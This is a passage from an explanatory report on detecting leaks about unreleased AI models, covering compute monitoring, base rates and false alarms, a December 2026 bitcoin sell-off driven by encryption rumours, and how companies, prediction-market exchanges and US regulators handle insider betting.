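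Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner tried to disguise it. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest combining images with inspections, information from data-centre suppliers and whistleblowers. They argue that whistleblowers could be useful even if a developer split a project among many small sites, because the people working on it would still know about it.

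Even a perfect map of data centres would not show what the chips were being used for. An H100's theoretical top speed is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 8-bit format that Epoch AI uses for comparison. At that speed, a site with 10,000 of them would need about six days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the training limit in one of the proposed agreements. A real run would take longer because chips seldom reach their top speed. The same chips could be used to answer customers' questions the following week, and the site would look the same in a satellite picture.

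This is why proposals for checking compliance emphasize access. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) treats unusually high power use as a reason for an in-person inspection. Other measures include tamper-resistant cameras, devices that monitor power and network traffic, and repeating some of the declared work to see whether the results match. An outsider watching a commercial laboratory has none of these, and often doesn't even know which laboratory is using a site, since companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power under agreements whose details are secret. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user in its entry for Omaha, but marks this as speculative.

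Even if outsiders knew the user and how much computing a run used, they would still know little about the resulting model. Koopmanschap and Barten note that better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, so a later model can match an earlier one with far fewer chips. A laboratory can also use a large run for an experiment that fails. The $10 billion order allowed outsiders to estimate how much power Anthropic's new racks would draw, but not how well a model trained on them would write code.

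## Why most alarms are false

Anyone who monitors bets, share prices, software, job adverts and building sites will get regular alarms. Most will be false even if every detector works well, because cases without a leak far outnumber cases with one.

Invented figures show how large this effect is. Suppose that 1 case in 200 involves a leak, where a case is one unreleased model in one month. A detector flags 70% of the leaks and 5% of the leak-free cases. Over 20,000 cases it would raise these alarms:

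| | Cases | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | 100 | 70 |
| No leak | 19,900 | 995 |
| Total | 20,000 | 1,065 |

Only 70 of the 1,065 alarms are right, or 6.6%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the same answer directly:

P(leak | alarm) = (0.70 × 0.005) / (0.70 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.995) ≈ 0.066

An alarm raises the chance of a leak from 0.5% to 6.6%, so about 14 of every 15 alarms are false. The 70% hit rate is the share of leaks that trigger an alarm, not the chance that an alarm is right.

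Catching every leak instead of 70% of them would help little, because only 9.1% of the detector's alarms would be right. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would help much more. Even if the detector still caught 70% of leaks, 26% of its alarms would be right.

The base rate of leaks matters just as much. With the original detector, an alarm is right 1.4% of the time if 1 case in 1,000 involves a leak, and 22% of the time if 1 in 50 does. Nobody knows the rate for AI laboratories, but a watcher can raise it by choosing which cases to monitor. A contract on a launch date that hundreds of employees already know is more likely to attract an insider than one on next year's benchmark scores, which nobody knows.

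### Sixty tests a day

Now suppose the watcher follows 60 signals, say 20 prediction-market contracts, 15 share prices, 15 software packages and 10 job boards. The watcher checks each one daily and raises an alarm when it reaches a level that chance alone would produce 1% of the time. If nothing ever leaks, the expected number of alarms in a year is

60 × 365 × 0.01 = 219

If 60 independent signals each have a 1% chance of a false alarm on a given day, the chance of at least one that day is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45%. Signals that move together produce the same number of false alarms per year on average, but the alarms come in clusters. A drop in technology shares might set off a dozen alarms in one afternoon, and the watcher could easily take them as confirming one another.

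A simple remedy is to divide the 1% by the number of signals. Each signal then has to reach a level that chance would produce 0.017% of the time, and the expected number of false alarms falls below four a year. The stricter level also misses more leaks. If the ordinary variation follows a bell curve, the 1% level is 2.3 standard deviations above the average and the stricter level is 3.6. A leak that typically raises a signal by three standard deviations would be detected 75% of the time at the 1% level and 28% of the time at the stricter level.

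Share prices and betting odds also have extreme days more often than a bell curve predicts, so the real number of false alarms would be higher. Counting past alarms avoids assuming a bell curve, but an event with a 0.017% chance each day happens about once in 16 years, and no AI product has a record that long.

Looking back from a known announcement makes the problem worse. A watcher who examines 60 signals over five periods, from the last day to the last month, runs 300 tests. If the tests were independent, at least one would be significant at the 1% level 95% of the time, even without a leak. Overlapping periods lower that figure somewhat, but someone who searches long enough after a big launch will usually find a suspicious chart.

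### Ordinary causes that look like leaks

Chance explains only some false alarms. Many signals move for a real reason that has nothing to do with a leak.

Outsiders can guess launch dates better than chance from launch habits alone. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra all came out on a Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. Someone who expects a launch within three weeks and picks a day at random has a 1 in 21 chance of being right. Picking only from the nine Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays in that period raises the chance to 1 in 9. To test whether a successful bet points to a leak, a watcher should write down what an outsider could have forecast when the bet was placed, using past gaps between launches, weekdays and published hints. The bet is suspicious only if that forecast gave little reason to make it.

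Scheduled events, such as developer conferences and earnings reports, increase trading even without a leak, so the baseline should include earlier events where the company announced nothing important. The direction of the trades also helps distinguish leaks from ordinary anticipation. Traders who expect news but don't know what it will be buy both options that pay if the share rises and options that pay if it falls, whereas someone with a leak usually buys only one kind.

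Traders who copy each other can make one bet look like the work of many insiders. A watcher can check for this by removing every purchase made within, say, an hour after a large visible one in the same direction. If the alarm disappears, only the original bet needs explaining. Accounts that also copied the same trader's losing bets in other markets are almost certainly followers.

A prediction-market contract's price can also jump because traders reinterpret its wording. If a contract on GPT-6 Astra did not make clear whether OpenAI's preview counted as a release, a single comment about the rules could have moved its price sharply. An analyst can check for this by looking at a contract on the same launch with different rules. A leaked date should move both prices, while an argument about wording should move only one.

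Hedging, which means buying protection against a loss elsewhere, can look like a confident bet. Suppose an app developer expects to lose $50,000 of business if a rival's model launches this month. The developer could buy 50,000 Yes shares at 20 cents each, for $10,000. If the launch happens, the shares pay $50,000, which covers the loss. A single purchase like this looks the same as an insider's. Over many purchases, though, a hedger's 20-cent shares should win about one time in five, far less often than an insider's.

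Rumours move prices whether or not they are true. A watcher should look for the earliest public version of a rumour and check whether the price moved before it. A move caused by a false rumour should reverse once people stop believing it, but that takes time, and other news may keep the price from returning to its earlier level. Sometimes people invent a rumour to explain a price that has already moved.

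### Bitcoin, 30 November to 6 December 2026

The rumours about broken encryption in late 2026 seem to have begun this way. Alex Thorn, head of research at the cryptocurrency investment company Galaxy Digital, looked for their origin and found no post earlier than one from 15 November, according to CoinTurk's *Bitcoin söylentisi günler içinde büyüdü, kanıt ortaya konmadı*. In that post, an account on X claimed to have heard that an AI laboratory had broken ECDSA, a method bitcoin uses for digital signatures, and offered this as an explanation for falling prices.

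Some real information was circulating too. Anthropic had shared its research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new encryption standards, with a small circle of cryptographers, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Fears of a Bitcoin Doomsday*. A review group received drafts on 16 November. Four days later, and ten days before publication, the researcher Anthony Leverrier asked publicly whether someone had found an attack on a lattice problem called Ring-LWE. He had the right field, but a specialist could have heard a leak or guessed.

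The table shows the week that followed, in GMT. The 3 December prices come from the exchange Hyperliquid and the others from several sources, so small differences between days mean little.

| Time (GMT) | Event | Bitcoin price |
|---|---|---|
| 30 Nov, afternoon in New York | Rumours that a laboratory has broken RSA | $58,013 |
| 30 Nov, 23:01 | Anthropic publishes its lattice papers | |
| 1 Dec, by 17:00 | Bitcoin and technology shares rise | Nearly $61,000 |
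| 2 Dec, by about 18:00 | The NSA urges a faster change of encryption | Above $59,000 |
| 3 Dec, 03:25 | Cloudflare's chief executive posts a warning | $59,382 |
| 3 Dec, 04:17 | First sustained selling | $59,258 |
| 3 Dec, 05:18 | Elon Musk warns about older cryptography | $58,404 |
| 3 Dec, 09:15 | Steepest part of the day's fall begins | $55,917 |
| 3 Dec, 12:13 | Cloudflare announces faster security upgrades | |
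| 3 Dec, 12:55 | Day's low | $50,823 |
| 4 Dec, 19:54 | Martin Shkreli posts the P = BQP claim | About $48,000 |
| 4 Dec, 22:40 | Sudden fall begins | About $48,100 |
| 4 Dec, about 23:15 | Day's low | $41,985 |
| 5 Dec, morning in New York | Week's low | About $40,900 |
| 5 Dec, 17:21 | Anthropic and OpenAI publish their joint statement | $43,300, then $44,900 |
| 6 Dec, 02:00 | | $43,540 |
| 6 Dec, evening in Frankfurt | | About $46,000 |

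An accurate leak was available on the first morning. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi wrote on 30 November that an advance copy of Anthropic's work contained a significant result that did not concern RSA. Kobeissi also posted a hash of the paper's title, a short code that others could use to check their guesses. Within an hour, another researcher had found a title that matched. Bitcoin still fell to $58,013 that afternoon, according to Freedom Bunker's *Bitcoin Hit $58K On “AI Broke Encryption” Panic* (2026), a repost on a commentary site. Traders who believed the RSA rumour either missed this better source or didn't trust it.

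Bitcoin's price recovered the next day. *Bitcoin gets a respite, rallies past $60,000 as it dodges quantum threats* (Grigera Naón, 2026) attributes the recovery to relief at Anthropic's papers, but also to a general rise in shares that day. Nvidia gained more than 3.5%.

The official warning on 2 December had little immediate effect. Slashdot's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) appeared at about 18:00 GMT, and more than nine hours later bitcoin was still trading at $59,382.

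Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, told followers on X that the company had received information about something important. Seventeen minutes later he advised them to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures. When asked whether someone had broken RSA-2048, he answered that there were worse things, and later deleted the reply.

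On Friday evening the investor Martin Shkreli posted that OpenAI had told US intelligence agencies of a proof that P = BQP. Such a proof would mean that ordinary computers could efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can, including those that protect bitcoin's signatures. Shkreli cited unnamed sources and gave no evidence.

Dan Roberts, a scientist at OpenAI, replied that the company did not have this result, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also denied it. Shkreli then attributed the proof to a mathematician connected to OpenAI instead of an employee, according to Financial Watch's *Bitcoin Falls as OpenAI Researchers Deny Viral Cryptography Claim* (2026). *Albanian-American’s OpenAI claim rattles markets as Bitcoin falls below $41,000* quotes him as admitting, "I don't even know what those letters mean".

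The denials from OpenAI addressed the P = BQP claim in Shkreli's post, but not his claim that researchers had found serious weaknesses in P-256, an elliptic curve that protects much of the internet.

The next day, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that real weaknesses existed, but they did not name the affected systems or mention bitcoin. This made Prince's warning look better founded but left the claims about RSA, P-256 and bitcoin's own curve unconfirmed. Bitcoin uses the curve secp256k1 rather than P-256, so even a proven weakness in P-256 would not by itself show that bitcoin was unsafe.

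### What the price could not show

Employees and officials must have known of the weaknesses before the warning on 2 December, but this large secret did not clearly show in the price of bitcoin, which rose by more than 4% on 1 December. A few insiders may have sold during November, but nobody could have noticed their sales, because investors withdrew a record $5.8 billion from US bitcoin funds that month, by the figure Grigera Naón cites, and bitcoin lost more than a fifth of its value.

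The later crash also could not reveal what the companies had found. In The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), cryptocurrency investor Nic Carter suggested two explanations for the NSA's warning. Either a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to attack RSA or elliptic curves, or the agency was worried about the lattice result. A frightened investor would sell in either case. The joint statement made the lattice explanation unlikely, because the companies wrote that the weaknesses had nothing to do with those papers.

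The size of the fall in bitcoin's price is a poor measure of the news that started it. Many traders had borrowed to bet that bitcoin would rise, and exchanges close such positions automatically when the trader's deposit no longer covers the loss. Each forced sale lowers the price further and can force another. According to Mint's *Bitcoin remains below $44,000 today*, net selling of bitcoin futures, which are contracts on its price, came to about $8.3 billion from Thursday morning. Net selling of actual bitcoin was $349 million.

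Friday's fall had several possible triggers. Shkreli's post came 2 hours and 46 minutes before the sudden drop, a long delay in a market that trades every second. Nicolle, in *Bitcoin tumbles below $42,000 for first time in nearly three years*, reported two other developments that day that could have added to the selling, an unexpectedly weak US jobs report and a New York Times story about hackers using AI to enter government computers. Freedom Bunker's *Crypto Cataclysm* (2026) suggests that the price fell because it had drifted down to a level where many traders had left automatic sell orders. Bitcoin Magazine found no specific trigger.

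The daily fall in quantum computing shares is weak evidence for the P = BQP rumour. If the claim were true, quantum computers would lose much of their purpose, so their makers' shares should fall. IonQ, Rigetti and D-Wave all fell by more than 10% that day. But the rumour was posted only about an hour before New York's main trading session ended at 21:00 GMT, and the Nasdaq index fell 2.4% over the day. Without minute-by-minute prices, nobody can tell how much of the fall came after the post.

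The reaction to Saturday's joint statement was the clearest of the week because the statement's timing is known to the minute. Bitcoin rose 3.7% within 25 minutes and lost the whole gain by mid-afternoon in New York, according to Financial Watch's *Bitcoin Recovers to $43,500 After Fall Below $41,000* (2026). Traders may have been relieved that there was no immediate threat, then noticed that the companies had not ruled out a problem with bitcoin. The rise and fall could also have been ordinary variation, since 3.7% was a small move that week.

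### The inquiry into alleged manipulation

Critics accused Prince of frightening bitcoin's owners in order to sell Cloudflare's security services. Cloudflare's shares rose 13% on 3 December, and the company announced faster upgrades while bitcoin was still falling. BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, examined minute-by-minute trading data, blockchain transfers and Cloudflare's official filings. It did not find enough evidence to support the accusation of manipulation, the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026) reported.

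The timing is the strongest part of its case. Bitcoin fell by only 0.2% in the 52 minutes after Prince's first post. About 60% of the day's fall came after 09:15, almost six hours after the post, and the price dropped 7.2% in the first 39 minutes of that period. Forced sales were heavy at the time, and traders on Hyperliquid alone lost $262 million of bitcoin positions to them in one hour.

This shows that Prince's post did not crash the market at once, but it may have contributed later. Prince wrote it late in the evening in New York. Large news accounts spread the warnings shortly after 05:00 GMT, and selling sped up at about 05:10, eight minutes before Musk's post. The price record would look the same if Prince's post had contributed to the selling but reached most traders an hour and a half late. BeInCrypto concluded that it could not measure the separate effects of Prince's posts, Musk's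 warning and the transfers of old coins.

Shares of Cloudflare's competitors rose by similar amounts, so the gain was not specific to Cloudflare. The filings also showed no open-market sale by Prince, the chief executive who had posted the warning. Seven Cloudflare executives had sold about $38 million of shares between 16 and 24 November, according to *Kripto para dünyası Cloudflare CEO'sunu suçluyor*. They sold under prearranged plans and missed the December rise, whereas someone trying to profit from the warning would have wanted to hold their shares until after the rise.

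The legal deadlines for reporting trades had not passed when BeInCrypto checked, and the filings would not show private holdings of bitcoin or bets on its price. BeInCrypto also has no power to demand records. The US Securities and Exchange Commission declined to comment, and no regulator confirmed an investigation.

The old coins are easier to explain. BeInCrypto found 58 mining rewards from 2009 and 2010, totaling 2,900 bitcoin, that moved after Prince's warnings. All of them went to address types that hide the owner's public key, which an attacker would need to start from, and they were still unspent when the inquiry ended. Owners protecting their savings would move their coins this way. The records don't rule out theft, but a thief with a working attack would have had less reason to leave the coins unspent.

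### Combining signals

A single signal rarely says much about a rare event, so a watcher has to combine several. The simplest way uses odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. With a leak in 1 case out of 200, the odds are 1 to 199. The detector's likelihood ratio is 70% / 5%, or 14, and the watcher multiplies the odds by it:

1/199 × 14 = 14/199, or a probability of 6.6%

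A second, independent signal with a ratio of 5 multiplies the odds again:

14/199 × 5 = 70/199, or a probability of 26%

A third signal with a ratio of 5 would raise the probability to 64%. Signals that are weak alone can therefore be strong evidence together if they are independent.

A second signal that only repeats the first adds no evidence of a leak. Suppose a wallet buys $20,000 of Yes shares and the purchase raises the price. Once the watcher knows about the purchase, the price jump is equally likely with or without a leak, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

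Most real signals partly overlap with earlier ones. Suppose an extra signal appears in 50% of all leaks and 10% of all leak-free cases, a ratio of 5. Among cases where the first alarm has already sounded, however, suppose it appears in 60% of leaks and 40% of leak-free cases, perhaps because many traders follow the same news. Its ratio is then 1.5, and the probability of a leak rises only from 6.6% to 9.5%. The correct ratio for updating the probability is always the one among cases that have already set off the earlier alarms.

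By this standard, the evidence in December that someone had broken bitcoin's cryptography was much weaker than it looked. The NSA's notice and Prince's posts probably both came from the companies' disclosures, while the price drop and the coin movements were largely reactions to public warnings. Treating them as four separate signals would have counted much the same information several times. The people who attributed Broadcom's mystery order to OpenAI also read too much into a real chip project.

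The absence of a signal is also evidence. If the extra signal appears in 50% of leaks and 10% of leak-free cases, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 50% / 90%, or 0.56. When the first alarm fires but the extra signal doesn't appear, the probability of a leak is 3.8%, not 6.6%. Multiplying only the ratios of the signals that fired overestimates the chance of a leak when others are absent.

### Testing a rule before using it

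These calculations work only if the ratios describe what a fixed rule would do. Before a launch, the watcher should write down:

- the signals to follow and the source for each;
- the baseline for each signal, including the expected decline of a deadline contract as time passes;
- the level that triggers an alarm and the period it covers;
- the evidence that would confirm a leak, such as a dismissal or a laboratory's own statement.

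To prove that the rule came first, a watcher can publish a hash of the document, as Kobeissi did with the title, and release the text later. The text should be long enough that nobody can guess it.

The next step is to run the rule on past releases, including ones with no known leak, because a false-alarm rate can't be calculated from famous cases alone. The comparison cases also need to resemble the suspicious ones, so a quiet model launch by the same laboratory is a better comparison than a football match. Nechepurenko's pilot shows what can go wrong otherwise, since its sports markets scored higher than the supposedly leaky ones.

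Small samples can be misleading. A rule that raises no false alarms on 30 leak-free releases could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 9.5%, because a rule with that rate would get through 30 cases without a false alarm 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 leak-free cases without a false alarm.

Ordinary weeks can supply many more cases for estimating a rule's false-alarm rate, since most contain no launch and probably no leak. But they lack the press reports, teasing posts and excited newcomers that precede a launch, so the rate they give is likely to be too low for the weeks before a launch, when a watcher most wants to use the rule. The rates for ordinary and pre-launch weeks are worth calculating separately.

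The hit rate is even less certain because so few leaks are known. If a rule catches 6 of 8 known leaks, the measured rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 35% to 97%. The known leaks are probably also the careless ones, so the rule may do worse against people who try to avoid detection.

If a watcher adjusts a rule until it fits past releases, its record on those releases is worthless as a test. Among 20 different rules that all have a true false-alarm rate of 5%, each has a 21% chance of getting through 30 leak-free releases without a false alarm. If their errors are independent, at least one of the 20 is 99% likely to look perfect. A watcher should choose the rule on older releases and then test it once on newer ones. This also shows whether the rule still works after laboratories change their habits.

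### Where to set the threshold

The right threshold depends on what the watcher will do when the alarm sounds. Let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm and M the cost of ignoring a real leak. If p is the probability of a leak, acting makes sense when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

The table applies this to three decisions. The costs are invented. The last column gives the combined likelihood ratio needed to reach the threshold from a base rate of 1 in 200.

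| Decision | F compared with M | Lowest probability worth acting on | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reporter phones a source | 1 to 20 | 4.8% | About 10 |
| A researcher spends a week on the case | 1 to 4 | 20% | About 50 |
| A watcher publicly names a suspect | 50 to 1 | 98% | About 9,950 |

The detector's ratio of 14 is enough to justify the phone call. Adding the independent signal raises the combined ratio to 70, which is enough to justify the week's research. Naming a suspect would require four independent signals as strong as the first, and public evidence rarely includes that many.

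A reporter might therefore reasonably follow up on an alarm that is wrong 14 times out of 15, but it would be reckless to publish a name based on it.

These ratios depend on the assumed base rate, which is the least certain number in the calculation. If leaks were ten times rarer, at 1 case in 2,000, every ratio in the table would have to be about ten times higher, and the phone call would need a ratio of about 100. A careful watcher repeats the calculation with several plausible base rates and acts only if they all lead to the same decision.

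## What laboratories, exchanges and prosecutors do about suspected leaks

Outsiders can rarely gather enough evidence to name a leaker. Laboratories, exchanges and prosecutors have a better chance because they have access to records the public never sees. A laboratory knows which employees opened a file, an exchange may know who owns an account, and a prosecutor can demand both sets of records and compare them.

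### Company rules on betting

OpenAI forbids its staff to use confidential information for personal gain, and a spokesperson told Wired that this includes prediction markets, according to Slashdot. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had recently changed its policy to make the ban explicit. Semafor contacted more than 100 businesses, including banks, law firms and hedge funds, and found that few had explicit rules on these markets. Google had no comment, although an account had already won large sums betting on Google's unpublished search rankings.

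Companies without an explicit rule on prediction markets often have a general one that could apply. Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* explains that insider-trading policies usually concern regulated securities, while codes of conduct often bar staff more broadly from profiting from confidential information. Matthew Gehl, a lawyer at Covington, said many policies contain provisions you could "squint and read to cover prediction markets". An explicit rule helps most after a dismissal, because the employee can't easily claim not to have known about it.

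Some banks already have such rules. JPMorgan Chase's ban on trading on confidential information extends to prediction markets, according to The Standard's *Wall Street banks rule on staff betting on prediction markets sources say*. Another bank may make staff give up their winnings from prohibited bets. Under these rules, the employer still has to work out what the employee knew. A ban on every bet about the company's own products would be easier to enforce, because the bet itself would break the rule.

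Since Anthropic's stock market listing, an employee who buys its shares because of an unannounced model has fallen under ordinary share-trading law. The rules for an employee who bets on the model's launch date are much less settled. US listed companies have to attach their insider-trading policy to their annual report, so Anthropic's first annual report should show whether its policy mentions event contracts, the type of contract used for such bets.

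### Finding the source

A laboratory can prevent some leaks by telling fewer people about its work, which also leaves fewer suspects when a leak does occur. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened access to sensitive work. While the company was developing its o1 model, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared offices. Restricting access works better for a training method than for a launch date, which marketing staff, engineers and partner companies all need to know.

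A company can also give each reader a slightly different copy of a document. Suppose a memo has ten places where either of two wordings would do. Choosing one wording at each place gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, enough to give each employee of a 1,000-person company a unique copy. If a newspaper prints the memo, the company looks up whose version it was. Elon Musk has described catching a leaker at Tesla with emails that differed only in whether one or two spaces followed each sentence.

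The marks disappear if a reporter paraphrases the memo, and a date is too short to hide any. A company could instead give each team a different provisional date and see which one turns up in bets, but some teams would then be working to a false schedule. Even an intact mark shows only whose copy got out, since a colleague may have photographed it or an intruder may have taken it.

Access records have the same weakness, but investigators can combine them with other evidence. In 2017 the US government looked for the person who had leaked a classified report to a news site. Records showed that six people had printed it, and one of them, the contractor Reality Winner, had been in email contact with the site. Winner later pleaded guilty. When hundreds of people have seen a launch date, investigators start with a far longer list.

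### What exchanges forbid and how they check

Polymarket and its main rival, Kalshi, tightened their rules on 23 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026) reports that Polymarket's users may not trade on stolen confidential information, trade on illegal tips, or bet on an event they can influence. The rules apply to its small US exchange and to its offshore site, where most trading takes place.

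Polymarket bans trades that violate a "preexisting duty or obligation of trust or confidence", even if the trader got the information secondhand, according to Venable's *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026). Kalshi and Polymarket also bar people from trading contracts tied to their employers, according to Macey and Enriques's *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (2026). An exchange that knows where a trader works can enforce this rule without knowing what information the trader had seen.

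Kalshi gives each proposed market a risk score, and product releases are among the subjects that raise it. If the score is high enough, Kalshi collects traders' employment details before they can bet and screens out likely insiders. It may refuse to list a minor market with a high score.

Kalshi's election checks show how easily such screening misses people. The exchange compares its users with the campaign staff named in official spending records and says it has blocked dozens of them. But NPR's *Campaign staffers keep trying to bet on races* (2026) found a staffer on those records who had still been able to trade. The records also omit volunteers, lawyers, pollsters and subcontractors. AI laboratories don't publish staff lists, so for bets on AI, Kalshi depends largely on traders telling the truth about their jobs. An employee's relative could answer truthfully and still get through.

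Polymarket's offshore site lets people trade without giving their names, so its investigators start from the trades. Shana Bautista, a former FBI official, leads a team of 16 that combines data from social media, cryptocurrency companies and banking partners, according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026). An account with enough warning signs triggers an alert, and before the November 2026 midterm elections the team was receiving hundreds of alerts a day. At 300 a day, each member would have had about 19 to assess if all 16 worked every day.

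Bautista told NPR that the team had never had a case in which it could not potentially identify the people involved. Outsiders have more difficulty. When the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group, tried to identify the owners of suspicious wallets, it ran into routing wallets that pool many users' money.

Kalshi's alerts are mostly false or trivial. Two members of its independent oversight committee reviewed more than 500 million trades and nearly 900,000 alerts, according to Analysis Group's *Kalshi Adopts Surveillance Recommendations from Independent Committee* (2026). They found that traders had little opportunity to get secret information in advance in markets that made up about 98% of the trading volume. Kalshi agreed in November to concentrate on the riskier markets, which probably include those on AI launches.

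The exchanges publish few details of their cases. Kalshi reported more than 150 investigations, more than 20 referrals to law enforcement and 5 disciplinary actions for the first quarter of 2026. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) gives a figure above 200 for investigations in the same quarter, so Kalshi may have counted in two ways. Polymarket told NPR in July that it had made nearly 100 referrals to law enforcement, one of which had led to an arrest in the United States. Investigations can take many months, so the low number of arrests doesn't show that the other referrals were mistaken.

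Exchanges can penalize traders quickly. After an insider traded about $4,000 on contracts about YouTube, Kalshi froze the account before the trader could withdraw any profit. It then imposed a two-year suspension and a fine of five times the initial trade. In August 2026 it issued its first permanent ban, to the former congressman George Santos, over a bet on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. Tarek Mansour, Kalshi's chief executive, said about 100 people had complained within minutes, according to The Block's *'You're committing crime in broad daylight'* (2026). Far fewer people watch an AI model contract with a few hundred traders.

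A user banned by Kalshi can still turn to Polymarket's offshore site. A 2022 settlement with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, requires Polymarket to exclude US users from that site. The CFTC is investigating whether Polymarket has done so, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's CFTC Probes Kalshi and Polymarket While Defending Prediction Markets*.

### Why share-trading law fits badly

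The classical theory, the older of the two US theories of insider trading, concerns a company's duty to its shareholders. A director who buys shares just before good news comes out profits at the expense of people the director is supposed to serve. *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that event contracts have no shareholders, so nobody owes this kind of duty to the person on the other side of a bet.

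The misappropriation theory, which the Supreme Court accepted in 1997 in *United States v. O'Hagan*, treats the owner of the information as the victim. Someone who trades on a secret in breach of a duty to whoever entrusted it to them has in effect stolen it. The theory fits laboratory employees well, because they owe the laboratory confidentiality whatever the bet is about. But it developed in securities law, and Mitts and Ofir argue that most event contracts on geopolitics or the economy are unlikely to be securities.

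Prosecutors therefore rely on the CFTC's Rule 180.1, which copies much of the securities fraud rule. It bans trading on important non-public information in breach of an existing duty, and it also bans passing on such a tip. The CFTC stated when it adopted the rule that traders need not have equal information, so someone who learns a secret lawfully and owes nobody silence may use it. Applied to a bet on a launch date, the rule would probably work like this:

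| Who bets | Does the bet breach a duty? |
|---|---|
| An employee who has read the launch plan | Yes, the duty to the employer |
| A tester who signed a confidentiality agreement | Probably, because the agreement creates a duty |
| A friend whom the employee told | Only if the employee broke a duty for some benefit and the friend knew or should have known |
| A stranger who read files left open on the company's website | Probably not |
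| Someone who worked out the date from past launches | No |

Anyone who found Anthropic's unpublished Mythos announcement through the company's open file system and bet on it would be in the fourth row. Kalshi's risk score goes beyond the law by also covering people who hold secret information but have no legal duty to protect it.

The CFTC said in a February 2026 advisory that it could apply its rules to prediction markets. *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* (Giancarlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) connects the advisory to two cases in which Kalshi had disciplined its own users. The agency filed its first insider-trading complaint over event contracts in April, according to Lowenstein Sandler. The defendant was Gannon Van Dyke, the soldier accused of betting on the raid that removed Venezuela's president. A month later the CFTC also sued the Google engineer whom prosecutors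 had charged over the search rankings.

Rule 180.1 covers these bets only if they count as swaps, a question the judge in Van Dyke's case left for trial. A swap must be linked to "a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence", and the government argued that owners of Venezuelan debt could have used the contracts to protect against losses. A contract on the launch of a major AI model should meet the test more easily, since a launch can affect the revenue of the laboratory, its rivals and the companies that build on its models.

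Wire fraud is a broader crime that can apply whether or not the contract is a swap, but it requires that the secret be property. Mitts and Ofir point to *United States v. Chastain* (2025), a case about trading in digital collectibles, as a sign that information must have commercial value to the company that lost it to count as property. According to Steptoe, the judge in Van Dyke's case held that operational secrets were property because of their value to the military. A laboratory could argue that a secret launch date has commercial value because secrecy keeps competitors from timing their launches around it. The argument would be weaker for a model's name.

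A recent cryptocurrency case is closer to a bet on a launch date than the soldier's or the Google engineer's case was, because the secret was an employer's unannounced business decision and the trades took place on a decentralised exchange. A former engineer at the trading company Robinhood pleaded guilty on 16 November 2026 to using its confidential plans for listing cryptocurrencies to trade on Hyperliquid (Varona, 2026, *Ex-Robinhood Engineer Cops To Crypto Trade Fraud Scheme*). Because of the plea, the legal theory was not tested at trial.

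Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and the trial was due to start on 7 December 2026. Prosecutors expected the defence to argue that soldiers commonly made such bets, according to The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says*. The judge said other people's conduct was irrelevant unless Van Dyke at least knew of it and had been told it was legal. An employee of an AI company might try a similar defence, which is another reason for laboratories to write an explicit rule.

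### Bills and rules still pending

Congress has concentrated on war and on public officials. On 19 November 2026 the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, the first prediction market bill to get through either chamber (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*). It would ban contracts on war, terrorism, assassination and individual deaths. The CFTC can already block some of these contracts, but the bill would remove its discretion, according to The Block's *Senate passes 'Death Bets Act' to ban prediction market contracts* (2026). This Week in Gambling's *US Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act* reports that the House has to pass the bill before the session ends on 3 January.

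Macey and Enriques count at least eight bills in the current Congress, two of which would ban federal officials and staff from trading on secret government information. Another would stop members of Congress from betting on policy and elections (Revell, 2026, *New bill would ban lawmakers, their families from betting on prediction markets*). None of these would have applied to the OpenAI employee who lost a job over prediction-market bets. Mitts and Ofir doubt that the House version of the ban on officials would have deterred any of the bets in their cases, including those on OpenAI's browser.

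The CFTC's rules could matter more for AI launches. In June 2026 the agency proposed to make the misuse of secret information one factor in deciding whether to prohibit a contract. It has since sent a final rule on prediction markets to the White House for review (Jarvis 2026, *CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House Review*). On 23 November it released a rule on reporting trading data, with guidance on information that identifies traders (The National Law Review, *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule*). Some of that rule's requirements take effect 12 months after formal publication.

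The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share trading, is also watching prediction markets for insider trading. According to Stephanie (2026, *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading*), contracts on company earnings raise particular questions about which regulator is responsible.

### Should insiders be allowed to bet?

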